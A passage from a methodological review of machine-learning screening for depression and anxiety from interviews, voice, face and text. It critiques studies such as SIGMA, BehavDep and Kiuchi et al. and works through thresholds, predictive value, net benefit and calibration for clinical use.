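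A padding cue would probably be of little use in a clinic, because the number of utterances depends on the interviewer's questions and on how the transcription program divides speech. A different interview could weaken or reverse the relationship. Researchers can check for this cue by reporting the accuracy of a length-only baseline alongside their model's.

### What SIGMA learned about each symptom

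SIGMA's final stage borrows a method from psychological testing. It gives each participant a severity, θ, on a scale of its own and calculates the chance of scoring at least k points on question i:

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(aᵢθ − bᵢₖ)))

The discrimination aᵢ sets how sharply the answer changes as severity rises. The threshold bᵢₖ sets how severe the depression has to be before a score of k or more becomes likely. SIGMA can use more than one dimension of severity, and these figures are for the first.

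| PHQ-8 symptom | Discrimination |
|---|---|
| Feelings of failure | 1.48 |
| Low mood | 1.42 |
| Loss of interest | 1.33 |
| Poor concentration | 1.23 |
| Sleep problems | 1.16 |
| Appetite changes | 1.13 |
| Tiredness | 1.01 |
| Slow or restless movement | 1.00 |

The four emotional and cognitive symptoms all rank above the four physical ones. Tang and colleagues attribute this to what people talk about. A participant may talk at length about feeling like a failure, whereas a clinician would normally see slow movement. They cite an analysis of questionnaire answers from Chinese adolescents in which movement changes were among the more discriminating symptoms, so their low rank here may come from relying on transcripts. Video could add information about movement.

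The thresholds are less informative than they look because their order was largely set before training began. Tiredness has the lowest first threshold (−1.03) and movement changes the highest (0.88), so tiredness appears at mild severity and movement changes only when depression is severe. Tang and colleagues write that they did not supply this order to the model, but they set the starting thresholds from how often participants gave each answer. Across all 275 participants, 69.5% reported at least some tiredness and 25.5% some change in movement, which gives starting thresholds of about −0.82 and 1.07.

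SIGMA's accuracy also varied by symptom. Its rounded score matched the participant's answer for 65% of people on low mood but only 36% on tiredness. Most people answer "not at all" to the mood question, so that answer is easy to guess, while answers about tiredness are spread more evenly. Even on the hardest question, the rounded score was within one point for 88% of people.

### One score per modality

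Kiuchi and colleagues reduced the features much further. Their main interview model for the 103 people in Japan had five inputs: whether the person was in the adult or child group, and one score each for openSMILE features, HuBERT embeddings, Py-Feat facial measurements and transcript embeddings. They used factor analysis to calculate each score as a weighted sum that captures what the features in that set have in common.

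The counsellors who conducted the interviews did not know the participants' PHQ-9 scores, and every step of model fitting used only the training data.

The study's main measure was average precision, which is calculated by ranking everyone by predicted probability and averaging the precision at each true case. Precision at a given case is the share of true cases among the people ranked at or above it. If the only three cases are ranked 1st, 4th and 10th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average is 0.60. Ranking people at random gives an average precision of about the share of cases in the group, which was 0.233 here.

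| Model | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Adult or child group only | 0.332 |
| Group and four interview scores | 0.302 |
| Group and three interview scores, without text | 0.336 |
| Group, four interview scores and two extra summaries | 0.282 |

By this measure too, the interview did not clearly improve on predictions from the participant's age group alone, with or without the text. The extra summaries in the last row describe how segments of the interview cluster together. They did worse partly because the openSMILE scores varied about 35 times as much as the others and dominated the clustering. After rescaling, average precision was 0.300.

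These results do not establish that the interview model is worse than the baseline. When Kiuchi and colleagues averaged each person's predictions over all 25 rounds of cross-validation before comparing the models, the 95% interval for the difference in average precision ran from −0.198 to +0.142. The interview model had the higher AUC by this method, at 0.647 against 0.611 for the baseline.

The baseline's lead also depended on two children with PHQ-9 scores of exactly 10. Kiuchi and colleagues repeated the analysis with a cut-off of 11 for the children, which an earlier study of adolescents had supported. This relabelled the two as screen-negative and lowered average precision to 0.217 for the baseline and 0.234 for the interview model, with chance at 0.214. Among the adults alone, average precision was 0.212 for the interview model and 0.164 for a baseline that used only whether each adult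 was a student or a patient, with chance at 0.181.

Factor analysis could easily lose a subtle sign of depression, because it looks for features that vary together without using the depression labels. In voice features, that shared variation might come from the speaker's sex or the microphone. Allowing two factors per modality made almost no difference (0.303), but two is very few for an embedding of several hundred numbers. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well a richer model would do on the same interviews.

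### A study in which audio appears to dominate

Hu, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a system called BehavDep in *From Sparse Representations to Behavioral Insights for Multimodal Depression Assessment*. It first represents each video as a list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites its input using only a few active features at a time, then breaks the list into simpler parts. Another layer compares these parts with 45 named behaviours, such as "long pauses" and "reduced blinking", and the system combines the results over all of a person's videos.

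A chart in the BehavDep paper attributes the largest share of the model's decisions to audio. BehavDep receives no text, so the chart only compares audio with video and does not conflict with SIGMA's dependence on text. The paper's other experiments suggest that video contributes more than audio. The table shows results for MUD3, a collection of social-media videos.

| Version of BehavDep | Accuracy | F1 |
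|---|---|---|
| Complete | 83.3% | 81.9% |
| Without audio | 80.3% | 79.4% |
| Without video | 78.6% | 78.1% |

Removing the video lowers performance more than removing the audio. Hu and colleagues also edited the strength of individual behaviours and found that editing "slow speech" and "long pauses" together lowered the F1 score by 0.25 points, while editing "flat facial affect" and "reduced facial movement" lowered it by 1.84 points and changed the prediction in their example from depressed to normal.

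The chart and the ablation can both be right, as the example with two identical features shows. A model may rely heavily on audio even when other inputs could replace it, while the video contains more information that the other inputs lack. It is hard to tell whether that happened here, because the paper gives a formula for the importance of each behaviour but not for the modality shares.

The behaviour names also need checking, because the system learns to match its internal features to phrases, and nothing in its training requires the "long pauses" score to be high when a person pauses. Two mental-health professionals judged that the evidence in an example report fitted the user's behaviour, which is encouraging but far from a systematic test. Measuring the pauses in each video and correlating them with the model's "long pauses" score would test this directly.

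Hu and colleagues describe a PHQ-9 cut-off of 10 for the labels but do not explain where the social-media users' PHQ-9 scores came from. They split MUD3 8:1:1 into training, validation and test data but do not give the number of test users, so the precision of a two-point difference is unknown.

BehavDep also did well on DAIC-WOZ, again without text, with an F1 score of 0.75 for depressed participants. This is hard to reconcile with SIGMA's near-zero results from sound and video on the related E-DAIC interviews. Richer features could explain the difference, but BehavDep could also have relied on interview length or Ellie's voice in the audio. The paper does not test for either shortcut.

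### Small feature sets and a circular label

Small selected feature sets seem to give excellent results in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Language/Speech Markers Identification in Mental Health* (Drougkas, 2024), a master's thesis that also became a journal article. Recursive feature elimination reduced more than 150 text features and more than 150 audio features from DAIC-WOZ to combinations such as 20 text and 10 audio features. The table gives figures for two kinds of classifier from the article, *Multimodal machine learning for language and speech markers identification in mental health*, with F1 scores for the positive group.

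| Classifier | Features | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 20 text | 86.8% | 0.933 | 0.78 |
| Support vector machine | 20 audio | 68.6% | 0.616 | 0.12 |
| Support vector machine | 20 text, 10 audio | 86.7% | 0.927 | 0.80 |
| Random forest | 25 text | 85.7% | 0.918 | 0.73 |
| Random forest | 15 audio | 71.8% | 0.752 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 20 text, 10 audio | 80.9% | 0.864 | 0.63 |

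These models predicted labels that Drougkas and his co-authors had made from the transcripts, not PHQ-8 scores. They made the labels by setting thresholds for LIWC word categories such as sadness, anxiety, death and first-person pronouns. They tried 15 sets of thresholds and kept one that labelled 31.7% of participants positive, because about 30% had screened positive on the PHQ-8. The similar percentages don't show that the same people were positive on both measures. Two unrelated labels with these rates would still agree on about 57% of participants.

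The text models were therefore largely recovering a word-count formula from some of the same word counts. The selection methods chose the death category most often, and it was also one of the categories used to define the label. Drougkas and his co-authors acknowledge that the labels probably explain most of text's lead over audio. Labelling everyone negative would give an accuracy of 68.3%, almost the same as the support vector machine achieved with audio.

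The test design somewhat inflates the reported accuracy. According to the article, feature selection used only training data, but it describes cross-validation with no separate test set and gives one list of selected features instead of one per round. If data from the test folds influenced that list, the scores are too high. The researchers also compared the results of many selection methods and feature counts. With the support vector machine, accuracy was 80.4% with 10 text features, 82.0% with 15, 86.8% with 20 and 84.7% with 25, and they reported the best.

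Audio contributed little to this task, as expected with labels made from text. Going from 10 to 15 audio features while keeping 20 text features lowered the support vector machine's accuracy from 86.7% to 86.2%, a difference of about one person. Then dropping five of the text features lowered it to 83.0%.

### Reconciling the results

Most of the disagreement comes from differences between the studies. BehavDep has no text input, so it cannot show whether text would have been more useful. When *DepressionAgent* analysed video blogs with all three modalities, text was again the strongest by a wide margin. Drougkas's labels come from the text itself. Of the four studies, only SIGMA and Kiuchi et al. clearly compare all three modalities against questionnaire scores from the people recorded.

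The two studies may have got different results for text because their interviews asked different questions. Ellie's questions prompt people to describe symptoms, and Ishikawa and Duke's text scores rose sharply in passages full of such talk. The Japanese counsellors asked about happy, sad and angry experiences and about lifestyle. If people mentioned fewer symptoms as a result, a text model would have less to use. But Kiuchi and colleagues also compressed each whole transcript into one number, which could matter more than the questions.

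Applying both methods to both collections would help distinguish between these explanations. If SIGMA's text component worked on the Japanese interviews, the compression was probably the cause. If it failed there even after retraining, the questions or the small sample would be more likely causes.

For now, the evidence for text's contribution is stronger than the evidence for voice or face, at least in interviews that bring out symptoms. In Hamza-Cherif and Settouti's shuffling experiment on DAIC-WOZ, for instance, text ranked first by one accuracy measure and the face ranked first by another, and the models performed close to chance. When audio contributes nothing in one system, it may only mean that the system's audio features were poor. A convincing test would use features that preserve timing, exclude padding and interviewer speech, and show an improvement over text alone on people not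 in the training data.

### Prediction and cause

*Feature Importance* distinguishes three easily confused questions: how much a particular model uses a feature, how much information the feature carries about the outcome in a population regardless of the model, and what would happen if someone changed the feature. Ablation and permutation address the first two questions but not the third, which is causal.

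A model with few features is easier to interpret, but those features are not necessarily causes of depression. For example, a three-feature model that includes pause length might predict depression well because depression lengthens pauses, because poor sleep contributes to both, or because a sedating medicine slows the speech of people already in treatment. The model could be equally accurate in each case, and none of these explanations implies that teaching someone to pause less would improve their mood. Editing "long pauses" in BehavDep changes the model's output, but this is not evidence of how changing a person's pauses would affect them.

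Selection can also overstate the importance of a single feature. When several features carry similar information, the algorithm may keep one and drop the rest because of chance variation in the sample. To check for this, researchers can repeat the selection on many random subsets of participants and report how often the algorithm keeps each feature. If pause length appears in 95% of the reduced models, it is at least a stable predictor. But when some models keep pause length and others keep speech rate instead, the finding is about slow speech in general.

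Establishing whether depression changes the voice, which is the causal direction that matters for detection, requires a different kind of study. Researchers could measure whether pauses shorten as depression lifts during a randomised trial of treatment. Because a drug might affect speech directly, they would also want to test a treatment without drugs.

A signal can be useful for screening even if we don't know why it predicts a condition, as long as it does so among the people and in the setting where a clinic uses it. Knowing the mechanism helps to judge whether it will. Slower speech caused by depression should appear in many settings, although other conditions can also slow speech. The number of utterances in an interview with Ellie may not predict depression in other kinds of interview.

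## Screening for anxiety

Most research on automated screening concerns depression, and its results may not apply to anxiety. Few shared recordings have anxiety labels, and the usual label, a GAD-7 score, can be high in several distinct disorders. Anxious people are also often depressed, so a model can seem to detect anxiety when it only detects distress.

### Scarce labels and overlapping disorders

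Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Mental Disorder Detection with Psychology-Inspired Multimodal Stimuli*, list six existing interview collections. Only one, with 130 people, is labelled as an anxiety dataset. That label is doubtful because the paper they cite for the dataset is about measuring the severity of depression, and their table gives the dataset's scale as the HAMD, a depression scale.

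The shortage affects how researchers check their models. *Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) describes a model that detects anxiety in Reddit posts. When the researchers compared its features with those of the DAIC-WOZ interviews, 9 of 12 were consistent. But the interviews were scored with the PHQ-8, which measures depression, and the researchers accept that the comparison supports conclusions only about general distress.

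A GAD-7 score also gives little information about which anxiety disorder someone has, and different disorders may affect speech differently. *Predicting Generalized Anxiety Disorder From Impromptu Speech Transcripts* describes a study in which an app recorded 84 people at intervals for two weeks. People with more social anxiety used more words about seeing (r = 0.31), while those with more generalised anxiety used fewer words about reward (r = −0.29). This is weak evidence of a difference, because the researchers compared 67 word categories with four measures, and chance alone would produce about two p-values as low as the weaker result's (0.007) in those 268 comparisons.

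Researchers still disagree about whether depression and anxiety are separate illnesses or forms of a single tendency towards negative emotion (Lei, Chen and colleagues, *Symptom Patterns of the Occurrence of Depression and Anxiety*, 2022). The PHQ-9 questionnaire for depression and the GAD-7 questionnaire for anxiety both ask about restlessness, and their totals had a correlation of 0.846 in the test data of *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* (2026). The overlap also complicates research on depression. *Enhanced classification and severity prediction of major depressive disorder using acoustic features* reports that 331 voice features were related to the severity of depression, but the patients also had anxiety symptoms, which may have influenced the results.

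### Lasting anxiety and nervousness at being recorded

The GAD-7 covers the past two weeks, but a recording captures a few minutes in which many people are nervous because of the camera. Someone who worries every day but is relaxed about talking to a computer may therefore sound calmer than someone who is rarely anxious but tense on camera.

In *Exploration of Perceptual Speech Features for Clinical Decision-Support in Mental Health Care*, Lyberatos, Dervakos and colleagues (2026) analysed both induced stress and longer-lasting anxiety. The stress recordings came from StressID, in which 65 people did 11 stressful or neutral tasks, and the anxiety recordings came from about 200 people starting psychiatric care, who had filled in the GAD-7. They name shimmer, a measure of unevenness in the voice, as the most prominent feature in both datasets. But shimmer was lower in stressed speech and higher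 in people with anxiety, so a model trained to detect anxiety from stressed volunteers could rate anxious patients as less anxious. The difference in the patients was not significant after correction for multiple tests, so it may also be due to chance.

Lyberatos and colleagues' model of momentary stress is not convincing either. It had an accuracy of 0.70 and an F1 score of 0.81. They call the dataset balanced, but their published averages, which appear to be standardised, imply that about 71% of the recordings were of stressed speech. If so, labelling every recording "stressed" would give an accuracy of 0.71 and an F1 score of 0.83.

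Nervousness can be a useful cue if anxious people react more strongly to being recorded. But it would be unreliable, because a patient who records an answer every month will probably get used to being recorded. Researchers could test for this by recording people twice and asking each time how nervous they feel. If the model's scores fall the second time while GAD-7 scores stay the same, the model was partly measuring nervousness.

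### Speech tasks and remote interviews, 2022–2024

*Multi-modal deep learning system for depression and anxiety detection* (Diep, Stanojevic and Novikova, 2022) describes an early system with modest results for both conditions. The system used recordings from 3,543 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Participants described their day, a hobby or a trip, or listed good things that might happen to them. Separate models for anxiety and depression combined audio, transcripts and hand-built features. Macro-F1 was 0.57 for anxiety and 0.63 for depression, while F1 for the screen-positive class alone was 0.40 and 0.43, respectively.

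Diep and colleagues suggest that their model did worse on anxiety than on depression partly because only 12.8% of participants scored 10 or more on the GAD-7, compared with 25.3% on the PHQ-8. Their results do not fit that explanation well. The published precision and recall imply that about 28% of the anxiety test samples were positive, almost the same as for depression. If only 12.8% had been positive, the model's precision would have been about 0.18 instead of the published 0.37.

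In *A multimodal dialog approach to mental state characterization* (2023), 68 people completed 73 remote interviews with a virtual interviewer that asked about hope, secrets, anger, fear and emotional pain. In 21 of the interviews, the participant had screened positive for anxiety. The face was the best single modality for anxiety, but its AUC was 0.57, and the 95% interval (0.43 to 0.71) includes chance, which is 0.5. Combining speech, face and text raised the AUC to 0.71 (0.59 to 0.83). The researchers got 0.79 with nine features, but they chose to use nine after comparing results on the same people.

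Anxious participants opened their mouths less and moved their lips more slowly, especially when talking about fear or emotional pain. These are facial measurements, but lip movement also depends on how someone speaks, so the differences do not show that anxiety is easier to see than to hear. Discomfort with the recording could also explain them. Most participants described the experience as comfortable, although some felt under pressure to keep talking because they were expected to speak for at least a minute on each topic. Ratings in a follow-up survey did not differ between anxious participants and the others, but only 40 people answered it.

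Speech analysis can detect anxiety about as accurately as depression. Riad, Denais and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Speech Analysis for Risk Detection of Depression, Anxiety, Insomnia, and Fatigue*, asked 865 French adults to describe how they were feeling and sleeping. On 131 people held out for testing, the AUC was 0.77 for anxiety and 0.76 for a positive PHQ-9, which screens for depression. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.48 for anxiety and 0.47 for depression.

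However, only 19 of those 131 people had screened positive for anxiety. The F1 score for anxiety was zero in at least one age group and at least one education group, possibly because those groups contained very few cases. The system received only audio, but its encoder came from Whisper, a speech recognition model, so it could also have used the words people spoke.

### One video question for three conditions

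In *Multimodal machine learning for video based single question mental health assessment*, Grimm, Yilmam and colleagues (2025) tried to replace questionnaires for depression (PHQ-9), anxiety (GAD-7) and trauma (PCL-5) with a single question answered on video. Their model used the words and the sound of the voice in 2,420 people's answers to predict scores on all three questionnaires. Answering took 78 seconds on average, compared with 222 seconds for the questionnaires, and only 1.4% of participants were unwilling to be screened by video.

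The researchers work for Videra Health, which sells such screening tools. Videra Health's *npj Digital Medicine Publishes Videra Research on Single-Question Video Mental Health Assessment* reports that answers to the question "How have you been feeling lately?" identified about 90% of at-risk people for each of the three conditions. That figure means little without the specificity. Videra Health's *Research & Validation* lists AUCs of 0.90 for anxiety, 0.88 to 0.90 for depression and 0.85 to 0.90 for trauma. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, an AUC of 0.90 implies a specificity of about 70% when sensitivity is 90%.

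These are the highest anxiety results of any study here. The question probably helps, because it invites people to say they are worried or low. But someone who answers "terrible, I can't cope" is likely to score high on all three questionnaires, so good accuracy on each questionnaire does not show that the system can tell the conditions apart.

### Cancer patients and psychiatric patients

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing anxiety and depression in cancer patients*, recorded inpatients at a Wuhan hospital as they read aloud and answered questions. Of 1,049 samples, 14.4% were positive for anxiety on the GAD-7 and 17.3% for depression on the PHQ-9. The combined system detected anxiety less accurately than depression, with an AUC of 0.79 versus 0.89 and an F1 score of 0.74 versus 0.85.

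The gap may come from the design. Xu and colleagues trained their depression model on speech and text but their anxiety model on facial movement, which they expected to reflect tension. They do not report an anxiety model trained on speech, so it is unclear whether facial movement was the right choice.

The precision of 0.75 for anxiety would be lower on the ward. The published precision, recall (0.73) and accuracy (0.74) are consistent with a test set in which about half the samples were positive. At the actual rate of 14.4%, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 0.34, so about two out of three flagged patients would not have anxiety. Xu and colleagues give no confidence intervals and have not tested the system at another hospital.

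Lyberatos and colleagues found much weaker results in people starting psychiatric care. Using 82 interpretable features of voice and language, they obtained an AUC of 0.59 for anxiety and 0.63 for depression. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the cut-off was 10 on the GAD-7 for anxiety but 15 on the PHQ-9 for depression. Negative wording was the only feature clearly linked to depression. It also had the strongest link to anxiety, but that link was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

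The table compares the two conditions within each study, including the Zoom interviews of Jiang and colleagues.

| Study | Measure | Anxiety | Depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diep and colleagues | Macro-F1 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| *A multimodal dialog approach to mental state characterization* | AUC, best combination | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Jiang and colleagues | AUC, questionnaire labels | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Riad and colleagues | AUC | 0.77 | 0.76 |
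| Videra Health | AUC | 0.90 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Xu and colleagues | AUC | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Lyberatos and colleagues | AUC | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* | Sensitivity and specificity, set equal | 70.7% | 71.1% |

Screening was less accurate for anxiety than for depression in four of the eight studies and about as accurate in the other four, so it is not clear that anxiety is harder to detect.

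### Telling anxiety from depression

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model can distinguish anxiety from depression. They recorded 928 people, of whom 112 had anxiety, 67 had depression, 49 had schizophrenia and 700 were healthy controls. Participants looked at emotional pictures and videos, listened to sounds, read a text aloud and answered 15 questions. Clinicians confirmed the patients' diagnoses.

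The best model classified participants into all four groups with 91.9% accuracy, but most participants were healthy and macro-F1 was only 0.70. In distinguishing depression from anxiety, the model's accuracy was 69.4%, the same as a simpler baseline's. The percentages imply a test set of 36 people, with 25 classified correctly. Answering "anxiety" every time would have been correct for 22. The model seems to have recognised 19 of the 22 people with anxiety but only 6 of the 14 with depression.

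Separating anxious people from healthy ones may also be easier in this dataset than in a clinic, because 77% of the anxiety group were women and 73% of the healthy controls were men. A model that detected only the speaker's sex could therefore correctly classify 77% of the anxiety group and 73% of the controls.

Zhou and colleagues did not model people who have both conditions. *From the p-Factor to Cognitive Content* did include such a group, in a study that used written answers to a sentence completion test. Two text models sorted people into four groups, with these AUCs:

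| Group | BERT | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Anxiety only | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Depression only | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.79 |

The models often confused people who had only anxiety with people who had neither condition, and people who had only depression with people who had both. A model that measured only overall distress could produce a similar pattern, because it would identify people at either end of the distress scale fairly easily but often misclassify those in between.

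### Does an anxiety score add anything?

An anxiety score has discriminant validity if it measures something that a depression score does not. Without that, a clinician who sees a high anxiety score learns only that the patient is distressed.

Researchers can test whether a model detects anxiety in particular, rather than depression, by comparing people with the same depression score. Among people with a PHQ-9 total of 12, for example, some will have a GAD-7 total of 5 and others 15. Such a model should usually give higher scores to the people with 15. If its AUC within these matched groups is close to 0.5, there is no evidence that it detects anxiety in particular.

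When there are too few people to match, a partial correlation does a similar job:

partial r = (a − bc) / √((1 − b²)(1 − c²))

Here a is the correlation between the model's anxiety score and the GAD-7, b is the correlation between that score and the PHQ-9, and c is the correlation between the two questionnaires.

A positive partial correlation between the anxiety score and the GAD-7, controlling for the PHQ-9, is not quite enough to show that the score measures anxiety specifically. If a score measures only general distress and correlates at 0.50 with each questionnaire, and the questionnaires correlate at 0.846 with each other, the partial correlation is still 0.17. This is because the PHQ-9 measures distress imperfectly, so controlling for it does not remove all of the distress. Researchers should therefore also check that the anxiety score predicts the GAD-7 better than the model's own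 depression score does.

Another test compares the correlation between a model's anxiety and depression scores with the correlation between the questionnaires for the two conditions. If the model's correlation is much higher, the model has lost some of the difference between the conditions. *Voice Biomarkers for Depression and Anxiety* reports a correlation of 0.846 between the questionnaires and 0.999 between the scores of a model that uses 30 seconds of speech.

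Random errors on the questionnaires explain part of this gap, since they lower the correlation between the two totals. Xu and colleagues cite reliabilities of about 0.89 and 0.90 for the Chinese versions, which would put the correlation without random error at about 0.95. The model's two scores correlate even more closely, at 0.999, so they are practically the same number, yet its accuracy for anxiety looks respectable. The researchers call the reason an open question. One possible reason is that short recordings mostly carry information about distress.

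*COMPASS 2.0* (2026) supports this explanation. The researchers scored each PHQ-8 symptom from what participants said. The average of these scores correlated with participants' PHQ-8 totals (0.53 to 0.58), but the individual scores were poor at showing which symptoms a person had. The study covers depression symptoms, so it is only indirect evidence about anxiety.

*A randomised cross over trial examining the linguistic markers of depression* reports a similar pattern in word use. In the combined texts from all the tasks, six features were related to depressive symptoms. Only one feature, words about thinking, was related to anxiety (r = 0.26), and it was also related to depression (r = 0.24).

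*Depression and Anxiety Have Distinct and Overlapping Language Patterns* (Stade, Ungar and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that language can separate depression from anxiety. The researchers asked 486 people with varying levels of both conditions about recent changes or difficulties in their lives, and trained models to predict what the conditions have in common and what is specific to each. Language predicted severity beyond what clinical and demographic information could, and they conclude that the conditions have partly distinct language patterns. According to the University of Pennsylvania, where they did the research, frequent use of "I" and "my", sad words and a lack of positive words were relatively specific to depression. A model could therefore separate the conditions partly by recognising depression, without finding a clear sign of anxiety.

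Diep, Riad, Xu and their colleagues report separate results for anxiety and depression, but they report neither of these tests. All three groups collected both questionnaires, so they could run the tests on recordings they already have.

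## From a score to a clinical decision

A clinic that uses automated screening has to turn each score into a decision, usually by offering further assessment to everyone above a threshold. How many cases it finds and how many people it assesses unnecessarily depend on the model's sensitivity and specificity, and on how common depression is among its patients.

### What a threshold means for 1,000 people

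Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom would score 10 or more on the PHQ-8. With SIGMA's sensitivity of 0.59 and specificity of 0.90, it would find 59 of the 100 cases and miss 41. It would also flag 90 of the other 900 people by mistake. Only 59 of the 149 people flagged would be cases, a PPV of 40%. The general formula is:

PPV = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

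The table shows the same calculation for three other systems. The first is the late-fusion model that Hamza-Cherif and Settouti tested without leakage. The second is Kintsugi's voice tool, for which the calculation includes only people who got a definite result. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested the third, a model that uses sound and words, on 671 recorded calls between case managers and members of an American health insurer.

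| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 0.59 | 0.90 | 59 | 41 | 90 | 40% |
| Leakage-free late fusion | 0.41 | 0.67 | 41 | 59 | 298 | 12% |
| Kintsugi's voice tool | 0.71 | 0.74 | 71 | 29 | 239 | 23% |
| Insurer's calls | 0.72 | 0.72 | 72 | 28 | 252 | 22% |

The leakage-free model flags 339 people to find 41 cases. Choosing 339 people at random would find about 34.

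SIGMA's figures are very uncertain because only 21 of its test participants had screened positive. The 95% interval for its sensitivity is about 0.38 to 0.77, so the clinic could miss from 23 to 62 of the 100 cases. Its specificity is based on 35 people, and the 95% interval corresponds to roughly 35 to 220 false alarms. The standard deviation that Tang and colleagues report does not include this uncertainty, because it measures variation between training runs on the same 56 people.

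PPVs from research samples are usually higher than those in the table because the samples contain a higher proportion of cases. Kintsugi's tool had a published PPV of 69%, but over 45% of the participants had screened positive. Mazur and colleagues compare this with the 8.6% of Americans who have a major depressive episode, and acknowledge that the higher rate in their sample raises the PPV. In the insurer's calls, 56% of members scored 10 or more, and a rate that high would give a PPV of 77% instead of 22%.

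A PPV can look good even when a model performs no better than chance. Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument*, tried to detect depression in 316 pregnant women from their voices and postcode-level data on health and living conditions. The AUC was 0.494, no better than guessing, but the PPV was 56% because 56% of the women had screened positive. The PPV would be only 12% at a prevalence of 12%.

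The positive likelihood ratio, sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), avoids this problem. It is the factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds of being a case. The ratio is 5.9 for SIGMA, 1.2 for the leakage-free model and 1.02 for Wiley and colleagues' model. At a prevalence of 10%, the odds before screening are 1 to 9. A positive result from SIGMA raises the odds to 5.9 to 9, which is a probability of 40%.

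### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold finds more cases and produces more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many unnecessary assessments a clinic would accept to find one more case. Net benefit puts both kinds of result on one scale:

net benefit = cases found − false alarms / k

Here k is the number of unnecessary assessments that the clinic considers as bad as one missed case. The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people, again at a prevalence of 10%.

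| k | SIGMA | Leakage-free late fusion | Assess everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 54 | 25 | 53 |
| 9 | 49 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 37 | −34 | −125 |

A well-staffed clinic that would accept 19 unnecessary assessments per case gains almost nothing from SIGMA over assessing everyone. At a busier clinic that would accept only 4, the leakage-free model would do more harm than not screening.

Weber and colleagues report that their combined model has a higher net benefit than referring everyone or no one, however a clinic weighs missed cases against false alarms. They find the greatest benefit when a clinic is willing to refer people at low probabilities of depression, and conclude that the model may be especially useful for early detection. But almost any model's net benefit is highest at low probabilities, because false alarms are given little weight there. The analysis also included only 47 people,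 30% of whom were depressed, and the benefit would be smaller where depression is rarer.

### Calibration and individual scores

A clinician can read a score of 70% as a 70% chance that the patient has the condition only if the model is well calibrated. A high AUC does not guarantee this, since halving every predicted probability, for example, would leave the AUC unchanged.

A model's accurate probabilities can become wrong when it is moved to a setting where depression is more or less common. Suppose half of the people in the original group were depressed, and a score of 70% was accurate there, which means odds of 7 to 3. In a clinic where 10% are depressed, the starting odds are 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 1, so the same score means odds of 7 to 27, or a probability of about 21%.

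Another common fault is that the probabilities are too extreme. Researchers measure this with the calibration slope, b, by fitting:

log(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the predicted probability and q the actual one. If the predictions are accurate, a is 0 and the slope b is 1. A slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. In the Japanese interviews of Kiuchi and colleagues, the slope was about 0.1 for both versions of the model, even after recalibration. With that slope, and if predictions are correct at the group's average of 23%, people with predicted probabilities of 10% and 60% would actually have chances of screening positive of about 21% and 26%. A clinician would see a large difference between two people whose chances are almost the same.

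A clinic can correct a and b using its own patients, if enough of them have questionnaire scores. This brings the predicted probabilities closer to the observed rates but does not add information. After the correction, nearly everyone in the Japanese study would have a predicted probability close to 23%.

Small test sets cannot establish good calibration either. Weber and colleagues report an average gap of only 4 percentage points between predicted and observed frequencies. But if ten people each have a 30% chance of being depressed, two or four of them could easily be cases, a gap of 10 points. A test set of 47 people can be divided into only a few groups of that size.

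Even perfect calibration describes groups, so the clinician still has to find out which of the people with the same score are depressed.

### Errors in the questionnaire

So far, a "case" has meant someone who would screen positive on a questionnaire. If the aim is to find people a clinician would diagnose, the questionnaire's errors add to the model's.

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 people have major depression. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.85, the PHQ-9 would flag 85 of them and 135 of the other 900. A model with SIGMA's accuracy against the questionnaire, making errors unrelated to the questionnaire's, would then flag:

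with depression: 85 × 0.59 + 15 × 0.10 = 52
without depression: 135 × 0.59 + 765 × 0.10 = 156

The model would miss 48 people instead of 41, and its PPV would fall from 40% to 25%. Most of this decline comes from the 135 people whom the questionnaire wrongly counts as cases, because the model has learned to flag people like them. The real figures would be better if the model tended to agree with the questionnaire when the questionnaire was right.

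The choice of questionnaire also affects a model's measured accuracy. Wiley and colleagues applied an open-source Kintsugi model, trained on calls from about 35,000 people, to recordings of 136 of the pregnant women. Its AUC for the same recordings was 0.51 against the PHQ-8 but 0.645 against an adapted version of the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale. On DAIC-WOZ and E-DAIC, the model had an AUC of about 0.71.

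One possible reason is that the PHQ-8 includes questions about tiredness, sleep and appetite, which pregnancy changes anyway, while the Edinburgh scale is mainly about mood. The model's scores correlated most with answers to the question about crying (r = 0.26) and hardly at all with the physical symptoms. Wiley and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and the difference is only moderately significant (p = 0.02). They had also changed the Edinburgh scale's answer options. But the result is a good reason to test a tool against the questionnaire, and ideally the clinical interview, that matters where the tool will be used.

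### Error rates by sex and age

A tool with good average accuracy can work badly for some groups. *Validation of Machine Learning-Based Assessment of Major Depressive Disorder* (Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues, 2024) tested a speech model on 550 phone interviews with 267 German patients who were in hospital for depression or had recently left. The diagnoses came from structured clinical interviews. The table compares the results with those for Kintsugi's tool and Weber and colleagues' combined model.

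| Study | Group | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazur and colleagues | Women | 0.74 | 0.69 |
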